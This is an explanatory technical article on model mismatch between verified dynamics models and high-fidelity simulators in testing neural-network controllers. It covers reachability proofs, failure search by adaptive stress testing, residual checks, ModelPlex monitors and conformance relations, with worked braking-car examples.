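# Model mismatch between verified dynamics and high-fidelity simulators in the testing of learned controllers

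## What does a reachability proof claim, and what does a simulated failure claim?

Model mismatch is the difference between the mathematical model in which engineers prove a controller safe and the simulator in which they search for its failures. A learned controller is a neural network that controls a machine, for example by steering or braking, using behaviour learned in training rather than rules written by an engineer. Researchers in formal verification take a simplified model of the machine, compute all the states it can reach, and prove that none of them is dangerous. Test engineers run a more detailed simulator thousands of times to search for conditions that lead to an accident. They can find a crash even when the proof succeeds for the same controller.

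The verified model, M, is the simplified model used in the proof, and the test simulator, S, is the program in which the search for failures runs. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues due in November 2026, covers proof and failure search in one framework. In practice, the two methods usually run on different models, and their claims also differ in logical form.

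### The closed loop

When a car brakes for an obstacle, a sensor measures the distance to the obstacle and how fast that distance is shrinking. The controller, a neural network, turns these measurements into a braking command, and the actuator, the brake system, turns the command into force. The car itself, with its mass and tyres, is the plant, which means the physical system under control. The car slows down, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats, perhaps ten times a second. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the measurements the network uses to compute the next one. Analysing the network alone therefore cannot establish whether the car is safe.

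A version of this car serves as a standard test problem for verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round of a yearly friendly competition, in which four tools attempted 12 such problems. In the car problem the obstacle is another car, which suddenly slows down. The whole physical world of the problem consists of six numbers, namely the position, speed and acceleration of each car, and three equations per car:

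position′ = speed, speed′ = acceleration, acceleration′ = −2 · acceleration + 2 · command − 0.0001 · speed²

The prime stands for the rate of change. In the last equation, the acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second, and air drag reduces it slightly. The network has five layers of 20 neurons, receives the exact gap and speeds, and issues a new command every 0.1 s. At the start, the rear car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the front car, 79 to 100 m ahead, travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The front car then receives a constant command of −2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the gap must not fall below 10 m plus the distance that the rear car covers in 1.4 s, which is about 52 m in total at the initial speed. All four tools proved that the gap meets this requirement, the slowest in 3.2 s of computing time.

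### The claim of a proof

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the general form of such a model as a rule for one time step of length δ (with some letters changed here):

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + wₜ) · δ

Here xₜ is the state at step t, F is the plant's own motion, u is the neural network, and B is a matrix that specifies where the commands act. The disturbance wₜ can take any value in a fixed set W, called the disturbance bound. Given a set X₀ of starting states, an unsafe set U and a horizon of T steps, the proof establishes the following.

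*For every start x₀ in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances w₀, w₁, … in W, no state xₜ with t ≤ T lies in U.*

This is a universal claim, and no number of successful test runs can prove it, since X₀ contains infinitely many starts. It holds only for the given X₀, W, T and equations. In the car problem, the front car always brakes with the same command, so the proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes with −3. The equations also contain no disturbance term, so W contains only zero, and the proof doesn't cover a downhill slope or a worn brake.

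Another problem from the same competition shows how much the result depends on W. VerticalCAS is a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. For most advisories the pilot may choose among three accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. Tools that cannot handle all three may instead assume that the pilot follows one fixed rule. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but both find a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruding aircraft.

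The timing of control updates is also part of M. Three tools proved that a network swings an inverted pendulum into a required range of angles within half a second and keeps it there until the end of the first second. In their model, the network updates its torque every 0.05 s and holds it constant in between. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, in which the torque changes at every instant. Sasaki and colleagues report that a simulated run with continuous feedback, begun at a corner of the same starting set, misses the range.

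### How a tool computes a reachable set

The reachable set at time t is the set of all states that M can be in at that time, over all allowed starts and disturbances. A safety proof shows that no reachable set intersects U. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural controllers. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which contains the reachable set and may be larger.

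The simplest procedure uses boxes, with one interval per variable. The tool starts with a box around X₀ and bounds the commands the network can give anywhere in that box. It then puts the box and these bounds through the plant equations, adds the largest disturbances in either direction, and draws a new box around the result. The next step starts from this new box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe computing this enclosure for one step and repeating it over time as a standard use of a network verifier.

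In a made-up example, a car starts 25 to 26 m from a wall at 8 to 12 m/s. Each second, it travels as many metres as its speed in m/s at the start of that second, and its controller then subtracts half of that speed. The fastest car travels 12 + 6 + 3 + … metres, which is always less than 24, so no car hits the wall, but box arithmetic gives a different result.

| Time | Distances to the wall that M can reach | Distances in the computed box |
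|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 to 26 m | 25 to 26 m |
| 1 s | 13 to 18 m | 13 to 18 m |
| 2 s | 7 to 14 m | 5 to 16 m |
| 3 s | 4 to 12 m | −2 to 18 m |

The error first appears in the speed after one second. Starting speeds range from 8 to 12 m/s and speed losses from 4 to 6 m/s, but the box does not record which loss goes with which speed. The tool therefore subtracts the smallest loss from the highest speed and gets 8 m/s, although a car that starts at 12 m/s always loses 6. The computed speeds run from 2 to 8 m/s, whereas M allows only 4 to 6. The next step starts from the wider range, and after three seconds the box extends two metres into the wall.

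A collision reported on these grounds is a false alarm, a possible violation that no behaviour of M produces. Every true state lies inside the box, so if the box stays clear of the wall, every true state does too. Over-approximation therefore cannot produce a false proof of safety, and logicians call such a method sound. It can, however, fail to prove that M is safe even when it is.

One remedy is to split the starting set. If the tool handles starting speeds from 8 to 10 and from 10 to 12 separately, the two boxes at three seconds are 4.5 m and 1 m from the wall, and the proof succeeds. Real tools do the same but need more computation. To verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and ran for 58 minutes. Another remedy is to keep the relations between variables that boxes lose. The method of Akinwande and colleagues carries these relations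 symbolically from one time step to the next, and splits the problem further where the bounds are still too loose.

Sometimes neither remedy is enough. In one of the competition's problems, a small spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably. JuliaReach, another of the four tools, produced a proof only after the range of starting velocities was halved. The verdict on the full problem was therefore "unknown", which tools can report besides "verified" and "falsified", and which doesn't establish whether the controller meets the requirement. A "falsified" verdict is much stronger. CORA, for instance, first tries random simulations of M. If one of them breaks the requirement, CORA confirms that run with set computations, so the violation is a genuine behaviour of M.

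### The claim of a simulated failure

A failure found in the test simulator has the opposite logical form:

*There is a start and a sequence of disturbances for which S enters U.*

One failing run is enough to establish this existence claim, and anyone with the program and the recorded disturbances can check it by rerunning the program with them. The run doesn't establish how many other runs fail, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

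Falsification is the search for such a run. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three goals: finding any sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure, finding the most likely such sequence, and estimating the overall probability of failure. The difference between the first two matters in practice. The Stanford thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* points out that a tester can almost always force some failure in a large and complex environment. For example, a pedestrian who sprints into a passing car will get hit whatever the controller does, and the engineer learns little from it.

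Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. Lee and co-workers introduced it to find likely mid-air collisions under a prototype avoidance system, according to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) applies it to a car that has to brake for a pedestrian. The car approaches a crosswalk from 55 m away at 11.2 m/s, so it would arrive after about 4.9 s. A pedestrian stands at the edge of the street, 1.9 m from the centre of the car's lane, and starts crossing at 1 m/s. A rule-based driver model controls the car and brakes hard once the pedestrian is in the street. A second program, the adversary, influences the pedestrian's movement and the noise in the car's measurements, and tries to cause a collision.

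In symbols, the adversary chooses actions a₀, a₁, … so as to

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ U,

where sₜ is the state of the simulator and P the probability of the whole run. Koren and colleagues hand this problem to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward at each step is

- 0 if the simulator has reached a failure,
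- −∞ if the horizon has passed without one,
- log P(aₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the action's probability in the present state, in all other cases.

The middle line makes any run without a failure worthless, however plausible it is. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithms in the last line add up to the logarithm of the run's probability. The run with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable run that ends in failure. Suppose that two mildly odd movements of the pedestrian, each with probability 0.1, together cause a crash, and that a single leap with probability 0.001 also causes one. The logarithms total −4.6 for the odd movements and −6.9 for the leap, so the adversary will learn to prefer the odd movements.

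A failure reported as "most likely" is the most likely only under a model of the disturbances, which the tester builds from expert judgement or fits to recorded data. A different model would rank the failures differently. Reinforcement learning also only approximates the maximum, so it may have missed a likelier failure. Neither limitation affects the claim that a failure exists in S, because the crash happened there whatever its rank. But S may represent the world inaccurately, and Koren and colleagues call a failure that arises only from a simulator's inaccuracy a spurious failure. Such a failure does occur when S is run, whereas a false alarm comes from loose bounds on M's behaviour.

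### Why the two methods get different models

Set propagation needs equations for which a tool can compute bounds and a bounded set for every uncertainty, whereas a search needs only a program that runs. The AST adversary sends actions into the simulator and gets back only whether a failure has occurred and how likely the last step was, so the simulator can contain any software, including the car's complete software. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain that such methods are used because autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification.

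The 2026 competition shows roughly what verification tools can currently handle. Its networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The most complex plants have 12 state variables. In one of these, an airplane, mass and gravity are both set to 1, and the forces that the controller commands include all aerodynamics.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) uses a model that combines the usual simplifications. An aircraft taxis along a runway, guided by a camera on its wing. The plant consists of two equations, one for the sideways position and one for the heading. Nobody has a formula for the images the camera may deliver, so a small generative network replaces the camera. The network takes the position, the heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces a greyscale image of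 8 by 16 pixels. The original images were in colour and had 200 by 360 pixels.

| | Typical content of M | Typical content of S |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | a few equations of motion, often without forces on tyres or wings | detailed vehicle dynamics |
| Sensors | exact values, or a small network in place of a camera | simulated beams or images with noise, followed by the vehicle's own perception software |
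| Timing | a fixed control period, or continuous control | small simulation steps, with delays that can vary if the real software runs inside |
| Uncertainty | a bounded set without probabilities | a probability distribution |

Koren and colleagues provide an example for the sensor row. In their most detailed crosswalk simulator, the car detects the pedestrian with 30 simulated laser beams, and a filter with 10,000 particles turns the readings into a map of occupied space. Running that filter takes one function call, but bounding its output over a whole box of states would be a research project in itself.

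A model's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the system it stands for, in the respects that matter for the requirement. S is not necessarily the more faithful model just because it contains more. A simulator with detailed street scenes and a crude brake model has low fidelity for stopping distances, and three equations fitted to the actual brake may predict them better.

Still, verification can itself influence the choice of M. Earlier work on the taxiing aircraft assumed that the controller acts once per second. A controller usually performs better when it acts more often, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that the region which tools can prove safe shrinks as the control frequency rises, because each additional step adds over-approximation error. An engineer who wants a larger proven region therefore has a reason to use a slower controller in M than the one that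 would perform best.

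## When does a simulated failure contradict a proof?

A safety proof about the verified model M rules out failures only in runs that M can produce, so a failing run of the simulator S contradicts the proof only if M could have produced the same run. In that case, the proof is wrong, the verification tool has a bug, or the engineer encoded a different model from the intended one. If M could not have produced the run, there is no contradiction, because the proof is about M and the failure occurred in S.

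For a model with the one-step rule given earlier, the test is a short calculation. Suppose that S logs the states s₀, s₁, … of a run that ends in a crash. M could have produced this run if s₀ lies in the starting set X₀ and if, at every step, some disturbance in W takes M from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Solving the rule for that disturbance gives

rₜ = (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ)/δ − F(sₜ) − B·u(sₜ)

The residual is the difference, per unit of time, between what S does in a step and what M predicts for that step without a disturbance. The run contradicts the proof if s₀ lies in X₀, every residual up to the crash lies in W, and the run enters the unsafe set U before the horizon ends. If even one of those residuals lies outside W, the run does not contradict the proof.

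Some models also allow for measurement errors. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) defines failure so that a failing run counts only if disturbances from one fixed set and measurement errors from another can together produce it.

### A car with a slow brake

In a made-up example, a car drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 11.5 m away. In M, the car brakes immediately at 5 m/s², with an error between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², which is the interval W. At the weakest braking M allows, 4.5 m/s², the car needs 10²/(2 · 4.5) = 11.11 m to stop. The proof therefore succeeds, because in M the car always stops at least 38 cm short of the obstacle.

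In S, the same car brakes at exactly 5 m/s², but only after a delay. If the delay is 0.2 s, the car rolls 2 m at full speed and then needs another 10 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2.2 m/s. During the delay, M predicts an acceleration of −5 m/s², but the acceleration in S is 0. The residual is 5 m/s², ten times the bound. M could not have produced this run, so the crash doesn't contradict the proof.

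| Model | Distance needed to stop | Largest residual against the original M | Obstacle at 11.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, weakest allowed braking | 11.11 m | 0.5 | car stops |
| S, delay of 0.1 s | 11.0 m | 5 | car stops |
| S, delay of 0.2 s | 12.0 m | 5 | crash |
| M with a delay of up to 0.2 s added | up to 13.11 m | 5 | no proof |

With a delay of 0.1 s, the residual is just as large, but the car stops in time. If the residual is outside W, the proof doesn't apply to the run, but the run may still end safely. A car in M could also stop in the same 11.0 m by braking at 4.55 m/s² from the start.

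An engineer might raise the error bound from 0.5 to 5 so that the proof covers the delay. W then includes a disturbance that cancels the brake completely. Since a disturbance in M can last for the whole run, M now includes cars that never slow down, and no stopping distance can be proved. The delay causes a large error for only a very short time, and a bound that is the same at every moment cannot limit how long an error lasts.

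Modeling the delay separately works better. In the revised M, the car holds its speed for up to 0.2 s and then brakes at 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². It needs at most 2 + 11.11 = 13.11 m to stop. The proof for an obstacle at 11.5 m now fails, as it should, and a proof for one at 13.2 m succeeds.

### Where the two models can differ

The brake delay is a difference in the plant equations. M and S can also differ in several other places, and each difference produces a distinct pattern in the log of a failing run.

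| Place | Example | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | S starts the car so close to the obstacle that no braking can help | the first state lies outside X₀ |
| Plant equations | the brake responds late in S and immediately in M | large residuals just after a command changes |
| Disturbance size | S contains stronger gusts of wind than W allows | residuals outside W during gusts |
| Sensor | the network receives the exact distance in M and a noisy one in S | the command differs from the one M's controller would give in that state |
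| Timing | the network updates every 0.1 s in M, but sometimes only after 0.15 s in S | an old command stays in force too long |
| Meaning of the outputs | an output sets a deceleration in M and a target speed in S | the acceleration doesn't fit the command |
| Safety requirement | M counts only contact as unsafe, S any gap below 2 m | all residuals lie in W, but the final state is not in U |
| Arithmetic | S moves the car in coarse time steps | the residuals shrink when S runs with a finer step |

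Several of these differences can occur together. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a highway model free of collisions and compared it with the simulator supplied for the same case study. In the supplied configuration, the network's "brake" output lowered a target speed, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the range the proof assumes, and some of its crashes disappeared with a finer time step.

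A coarse time step can cause a simulated crash even without a brake delay, because many simulators calculate how far a car moves in each step from its speed at the start of that step. The braking car from the example needs 10 m to stop if its brake works immediately at 5 m/s². A simulator with half-second steps would calculate a stopping distance of 5 + 3.75 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 12.5 m and report a collision.

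The residual doesn't show which of the two models is wrong. Prebet and colleagues trusted their own model because the simulator violated the case study's written specification, but they point out that such a document may not always exist. Without one, somebody has to measure the real car to find out which model is wrong.

### How to find the difference in a failing run

An engineer with a proof about M and a failing run of S can proceed as follows.

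1. Translate the log of S into the variables of M, and sample it at the moments when M's controller acts.
2. Check that the first state lies in X₀, that the failure happens before the end of the horizon, and that the failing state lies in U.
3. Compute the residual at every step, for every state variable.
4. Compare each residual with W, and note the first step at which it lies outside.
5. Replace components of S with those of M, one at a time, and rerun the simulation to find which of them the failure depends on.

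The translation needs care because S may record wheel speeds and brake pressure where M has only a distance and a speed, and the two programs may measure distance from different points on the car. An offset of half a control period between the logs also makes every change of command look like a large disturbance.

Sampling too coarsely can hide a real difference between the models. In the example with the 0.1 s delay, suppose the engineer compares them only once per second. After the first second, the car in S is moving at 5.5 m/s. A car in M that brakes at 4.5 m/s² has the same speed, so the speed residual is 0.5 and just passes. Comparing positions reveals the difference, because the car in S has travelled 7.98 m, while a car in M that has slowed to 5.5 m/s by then can have travelled at most 7.75 m.

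The formula for the residual starts from S's own state at every step, so errors don't accumulate the way they would if the engineer started M and S together and compared their paths. The first step outside W is still the best place to look for the cause, because later ones may be consequences of it. For example, a car that brakes late may have to swerve and skid, and M may have no equations for a skid.

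Splitting the residual narrows the search further. If cₜ is the command that the controller in S actually issued, then

rₜ = [(sₜ₊₁ − sₜ)/δ − F(sₜ) − B·cₜ] + B·(cₜ − u(sₜ))

The bracketed term is the error in the plant equations for the command as issued. The rest of the residual comes from the command, which differs from the command in M if the network received a noisy measurement or ran late. In the brake example, both controllers command full braking from the start, so the whole residual comes from the plant equations.

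Swapping components then tests a suspected cause directly. If the engineer gives S the immediate brake of M, the car stops after 10 m and doesn't crash, so the crash depended on the delay. Sometimes two differences cause a failure only in combination. Suppose S has a delay of 0.1 s and a brake of 4.6 m/s². The car would stop after 11.0 m with only the delay and after 10.87 m with only the weak brake, but with both it needs 11.87 m and crashes. Removing either difference from S prevents the crash, so swapping alone doesn't single out one cause. The residuals help here because the weak brake lies within W, which the proof already allows for, and the delay lies outside it.

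If a failure disappears after a swap, the modified simulator may still have failures. The swap changes the car's path, so a pedestrian who follows the recorded movements may now miss the car. The engineer must search the modified simulator again to find out whether any failures remain.

### Running both methods on both models

Verification usually uses the dynamics model M, and the search for failures usually uses the simulator S, so a disagreement between their results may come from the difference in method or the difference in model. Experimenters often separate two possible causes with a crossed design, which here means applying both methods to both models. Searching M for failures takes little compute because M consists of a few equations.

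| Proof about M | Search in M | Search in S | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | finds a failure | either result | the proof, the tool or an encoding is wrong, or the search used values outside X₀ or W |
| succeeds | finds none | finds a failure | the models probably differ, and the residuals decide |
| succeeds | finds none | finds none | no conflict, but also no proof about S |
| unknown | finds none | finds a failure | there is no proof to contradict; the residuals show whether M shares the failure |
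| unknown or falsified | finds a failure | finds none | M allows worse conditions than S, or the search in S missed the failure |
| unknown or falsified | finds a failure | finds a failure | the controller itself is probably at fault if the two runs resemble each other |

When the proof succeeds and only S fails, a mismatch is not quite certain, because the search in M may have missed a failure. The residuals are therefore still needed. When neither search finds a failure, the proof extends to S only if M's behaviours include those of S.

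Most simulators are too large to prove anything about directly. If S is small enough for a proof, a single failing run of S contradicts that proof, and no residuals are needed. If the proof about S succeeds but M has a genuine failure, then M allows some behavior that S does not.

A failure found in M is certain to occur in S only if it occurs under every model error that M allows, just as a proof must hold for every such error. In the brake example with the obstacle moved to 10.5 m, M contains a crash because a car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² needs 11.11 m to stop. The failure doesn't carry over to an S in which the car brakes immediately at 5 m/s², because that car stops after 10 m. With the obstacle at 9 m, the car needs 9.09 m even at 5.5 m/s², the strongest braking that M allows. It therefore crashes at every allowed braking strength, and in any S whose brake stays within the bound.

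Yang and Ozay turn this observation into a search method. Their simple model has two placeholders for what it leaves out. One, p, stands for terms that depend only on the state and the command. The other, q, stands for terms that also depend on the disturbance. In their illustration the next state of the richer system is

x + u + w + log x + u² + u·cos w

and the simple model replaces the last three terms with p + q. The adversary, which chooses w, can work out p = log x + u² beforehand and react to it. It cannot react to q, so its choice has to lead towards failure for every possible q. They prove that a failure found in this way also occurs in the richer system, provided that for every state and command there is a p for which, whatever the disturbance, some q makes the two models agree exactly.

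### ModelPlex: deriving the check from the proof

Writing the residual check by hand is easy for a braking car but error-prone for a larger model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive the check automatically from a model with a machine-checked proof. Mitsch and Platzer designed the method for machines in operation, where a small program called a monitor compares successive sensor readings, but the same check can also be applied to a simulator's log. The check is needed because a safety proof about a model implies the safety of the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019).

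The running example is a water tank. The controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds. A negative flow drains the tank. The flow may take any value from −1 to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. Mitsch and Platzer state this model in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine control decisions with differential equations. Its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, can show that the level stays between 0 and m in every run. ModelPlex then derives this formula about two successive observations:

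−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The plus sign marks values from the later observation, and t⁺ is the time since the controller's decision. If all five conditions hold, the model allows the observed step.

To find the formula, ModelPlex starts from the claim that some pass through the model leads from x to x⁺. This claim is false for most pairs of values, so the prover cannot prove it in general. In the attempt, the prover turns the free choice of flow into "there is an f", adds the limits on f as a condition, replaces the differential equation with its solution x + f·t, and substitutes the observed values for the unknown ones. The remaining unproved conditions are plain arithmetic, and together they form the monitor. Sensor readings complete the proof for the run in progress. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on safety rules for self-driving cars,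 contrasts this with online reachability analysis, since ModelPlex does the heavy computation in advance and the monitor only has to insert numbers into a formula during operation.

ModelPlex produces different monitors for different parts of the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a controller monitor as a function that returns false if the controller violates the control part of the model, while a model monitor checks whether the model is accurate. Suppose a tank has a maximum level of 10, a current level of 8 and one decision per second, so the allowed flows run from −1 to 2. If the controller requests a flow of 2.5, the controller monitor rejects the request before any valve moves, and a safe default action replaces it. A request for 1.5 passes, and the level should be 9.5 after a second. If the sensor then reads 9.8, the model monitor's check fails,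 although the tank has not overflowed and the requested flow was allowed.

The brake example fits the same division. M allows the command to brake, so a controller monitor passes it. A model monitor's check would fail at the first sample, because it requires the speed to fall by 4.5 to 5.5 m/s per second and the car in S is still driving at 10 m/s.

A model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, when the machine may already be in danger. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe. The limit is necessary because no guarantee is possible for a plant that can differ arbitrarily from its model. Monitoring the safety requirement itself would not help, because the alarm would come only after the requirement had been violated.

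The central theorem guarantees that every observed state is safe if the run starts in a state that the proof allows and every pair of successive observations passes the model monitor. A failing run from an allowed start must therefore violate the monitor at some step, unless the proof or the software contains an error. A violation doesn't prove that the run departed from the model, because the formula derived for the monitor can be stricter than the model. For example, the tank's formula describes a single pass through the control loop, so a run that the model allows can violate it if the log records only every second decision.

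### When the true state is hidden

A monitor built from an exact model raises constant alarms, because no real sensor will report exactly x + f·t. The model must include the uncertainty before it is proved safe, and the monitor must check whether some allowed error explains the readings. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) derives such monitors. They check whether any force within an imperfect actuator's tolerance could have produced the observed change, or, when the sensor is imperfect, whether any pair of true states close to two consecutive readings fits the model.

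Checking readings in pairs can miss a slow drift. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes to be constant, with an error of at most 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings has to accept differences of that size. If the readings are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74, neighbouring readings differ by only 0.12 and pass. But the first reading implies a true speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the third a speed between 0.64 and 0.84, so no constant speed explains all three. Mitsch and Platzer solve this by tracking the range of true values that is still possible and narrowing it with each reading. If the range becomes empty, the model can't have produced the readings.

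The same caution applies to the residual check whenever M contains sensor noise. A single hidden path, with one true state at each moment, must explain the whole run, and explaining each step separately is not enough.

Monitors have also run on physical machines. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) generated controller programs with proofs that extend down to the executable code, and tested the programs on commodity robots. The safety of the machine then depends on whether the physical model is accurate, which the monitors check during operation. A strict model monitor can be impractical if the mismatch is large. In the highway study, Prebet and colleagues had to relax theirs because it would have disabled their safety mechanism in most situations.

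### Checking the conditions of a proof in an experiment

ModelPlex checks whether states follow one another as the model allows. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes a broader check of the conditions on which a proof depends. The engineer first writes down how events follow one another in time, which changes in a run matter, and what limits these changes must respect. A proof then establishes the safety property for the model under these conditions. The engineer runs the real system, reconstructs the order and timing of events from the recording, and compares them with the written conditions. The experiment therefore tests the safety property only indirectly. Muzy argues that if the conditions are preserved, the property transfers to the real system by construction.

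One illustration is a robot arm that assembles parts with a human worker. The robot waits for a gesture before it grasps a part, and the proof that it avoids collisions assumes a maximum delay between gesture and grasp. The engineer compares the delay in each handover with this limit, then checks the order of events over the whole task. If the delays exceed the limit, the proof doesn't transfer, even if the robot never touched the worker. Muzy provides no measurements for this case, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it.

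The proposal makes event order and timing explicit, which engineers easily overlook when they compare only positions and speeds. Its weakness is that the recorded conditions have to match the specified ones only approximately, within tolerances that the engineer sets separately. In the brake example, with a tolerance of 0.2 s on the brake's response, the run that ends in a crash would count as a match. The proof for an obstacle at 11.5 m assumed an immediate response, so it doesn't cover even a short delay. The property transfers only if the proof allows for the whole tolerance, as it does for the revised model with its 13.11 m.

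## What must hold between two models for a proof to carry over?

A residual check shows whether one failing run of S contradicts a proof about M. Concluding that S is safe requires a relation between the two models that covers every run, because no one can log the infinitely many runs S can produce. Researchers call this a conformance relation. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) defines conformance by its effect: if S conforms to M and M meets the specification, then S meets it too. How closely the models must agree depends on the specification. For example, ruling out collisions requires less agreement than proving that a warning always sounds before the brakes engage.

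### Reachset, trace and simulation conformance

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three relations of increasing strictness. The definitions start from a test case, which is a planned start and a planned sequence of inputs, such as braking commands. Runs of the same test case can have different outcomes, because the actual start may deviate a little and disturbances vary from run to run. A run's trace is its sequence of outputs, the values that an observer can measure.

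For a model M, let Yₖ(M) be the set of outputs it can reach at step k, T(M) the set of its possible traces, and Z(M) the set of its possible joint sequences of states and outputs. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Relation | Condition, for every test case | What carries over from M to S |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Yₖ(S) ⊆ Yₖ(M) at every step k | S avoids every output that M avoids |
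| Trace conformance | T(S) ⊆ T(M) | also requirements on the order and timing of outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Z(S) ⊆ Z(M) | also requirements on internal states |

Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum to illustrate the difference between the first two rows. It hangs at rest until a disturbance shifts its angle by either a or −a. Its speed is still zero, so the next measured angle equals the first. The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps, so checking each step separately would accept the sequence a, −a, which the pendulum cannot produce.

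*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where the gap is much wider. The output of S is a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5 that may start at any point in its cycle. M's outputs are all constants between −1 and 1. At every moment M's reachable set contains that of S, so the upper bound of 1 on M's output also holds for S. But the two models have no trace in common, and the theorem that the output never changes holds for M but not for S.

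Trace conformance implies reachset conformance. If S reaches an output y at step k, some trace of S passes through y at that step. M has the same trace, so M also reaches y at step k. The converse holds if M is deterministic, because each of M's reachable sets then contains a single value, and the only trace S can have is M's.

The term "simulation conformance" comes from logic, where one system simulates another if it can imitate it state by state. It does not refer to running a simulator. Suppose M and S both include brake temperature as an internal state, but only the car's position counts as an output. If M keeps the temperature at 100 °C while the brakes in S heat up to 400 °C, the positions may still agree exactly. A proof in M that the brakes never exceed 200 °C would then not carry over to S, even under trace conformance.

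Checking simulation conformance requires knowing the states. Engineers can rarely measure all of them on a real car, but a simulator can usually log them. Lützow and colleagues also show that an engineer can check logged runs one step at a time, since a state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. For the model with the disturbance bound W, this means applying the residual check to all logged runs.

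### Why safety needs reachset conformance

Trace conformance is stricter than necessary when only safety properties must carry over. Roehm and colleagues object that it usually leads to bloated and incomprehensible models. Roehm, Rausch and Althoff later proved in *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (2022) that reachset conformance is sufficient and necessary for transferring safety properties.

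Containment is sufficient for the safety proof to carry over. If M's reachable set at time t contains S's and does not intersect the unsafe set, then neither does S's.

To prove necessity, assume that safety proofs carry over from M to S for any unsafe set. Let the unsafe set be every output that M cannot reach at time t. M avoids this set by definition, so S avoids it too, by assumption. Therefore, at time t, S can reach only outputs that M can reach.

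This argument works only if any set can be chosen as the unsafe set. A single requirement may hold in S even if S does not conform to M. For example, the car whose brake responds 0.1 s late stops before the obstacle, but it covers 7.98 m in the first second, more than the 7.75 m that M allows, so S does not conform to M. A requirement that the car cover at most 7.9 m in the first second would hold in M and fail in S, but such a requirement is unlikely to be written down in practice.

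The theorem also assumes that both models receive the same inputs and that containment holds for every input at every time. Containment at samples 0.1 s apart does not guarantee containment between them.

The software used for the conformance check matters too. Reachability tools compute over-approximations, so an engineer may compare S with a set larger than M's true reachable set. Suppose M's true speeds after one second are 4.5 to 5.5 m/s, a coarse tool computes 4 to 6 m/s, and S produces 5.8 m/s. The engineer accepts S as conformant. A sharper tool then proves that the speed in M never exceeds 5.5 m/s at that moment, which is false in S. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) therefore requires the safety proof to use the same algorithm as the conformance check, or one that over-approximates more.

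### Proofs and failures travel in opposite directions

Containment has a direction, and reversing it changes what an engineer may conclude.

| Containment | A safety proof about M | A failure found in M | A failure found in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| M contains S | also holds for S | may not occur in S | also occurs in M |
| S contains M | may not hold for S | also occurs in S | may not occur in M |
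| Each contains the other | also holds for S | also occurs in S | also occurs in M |

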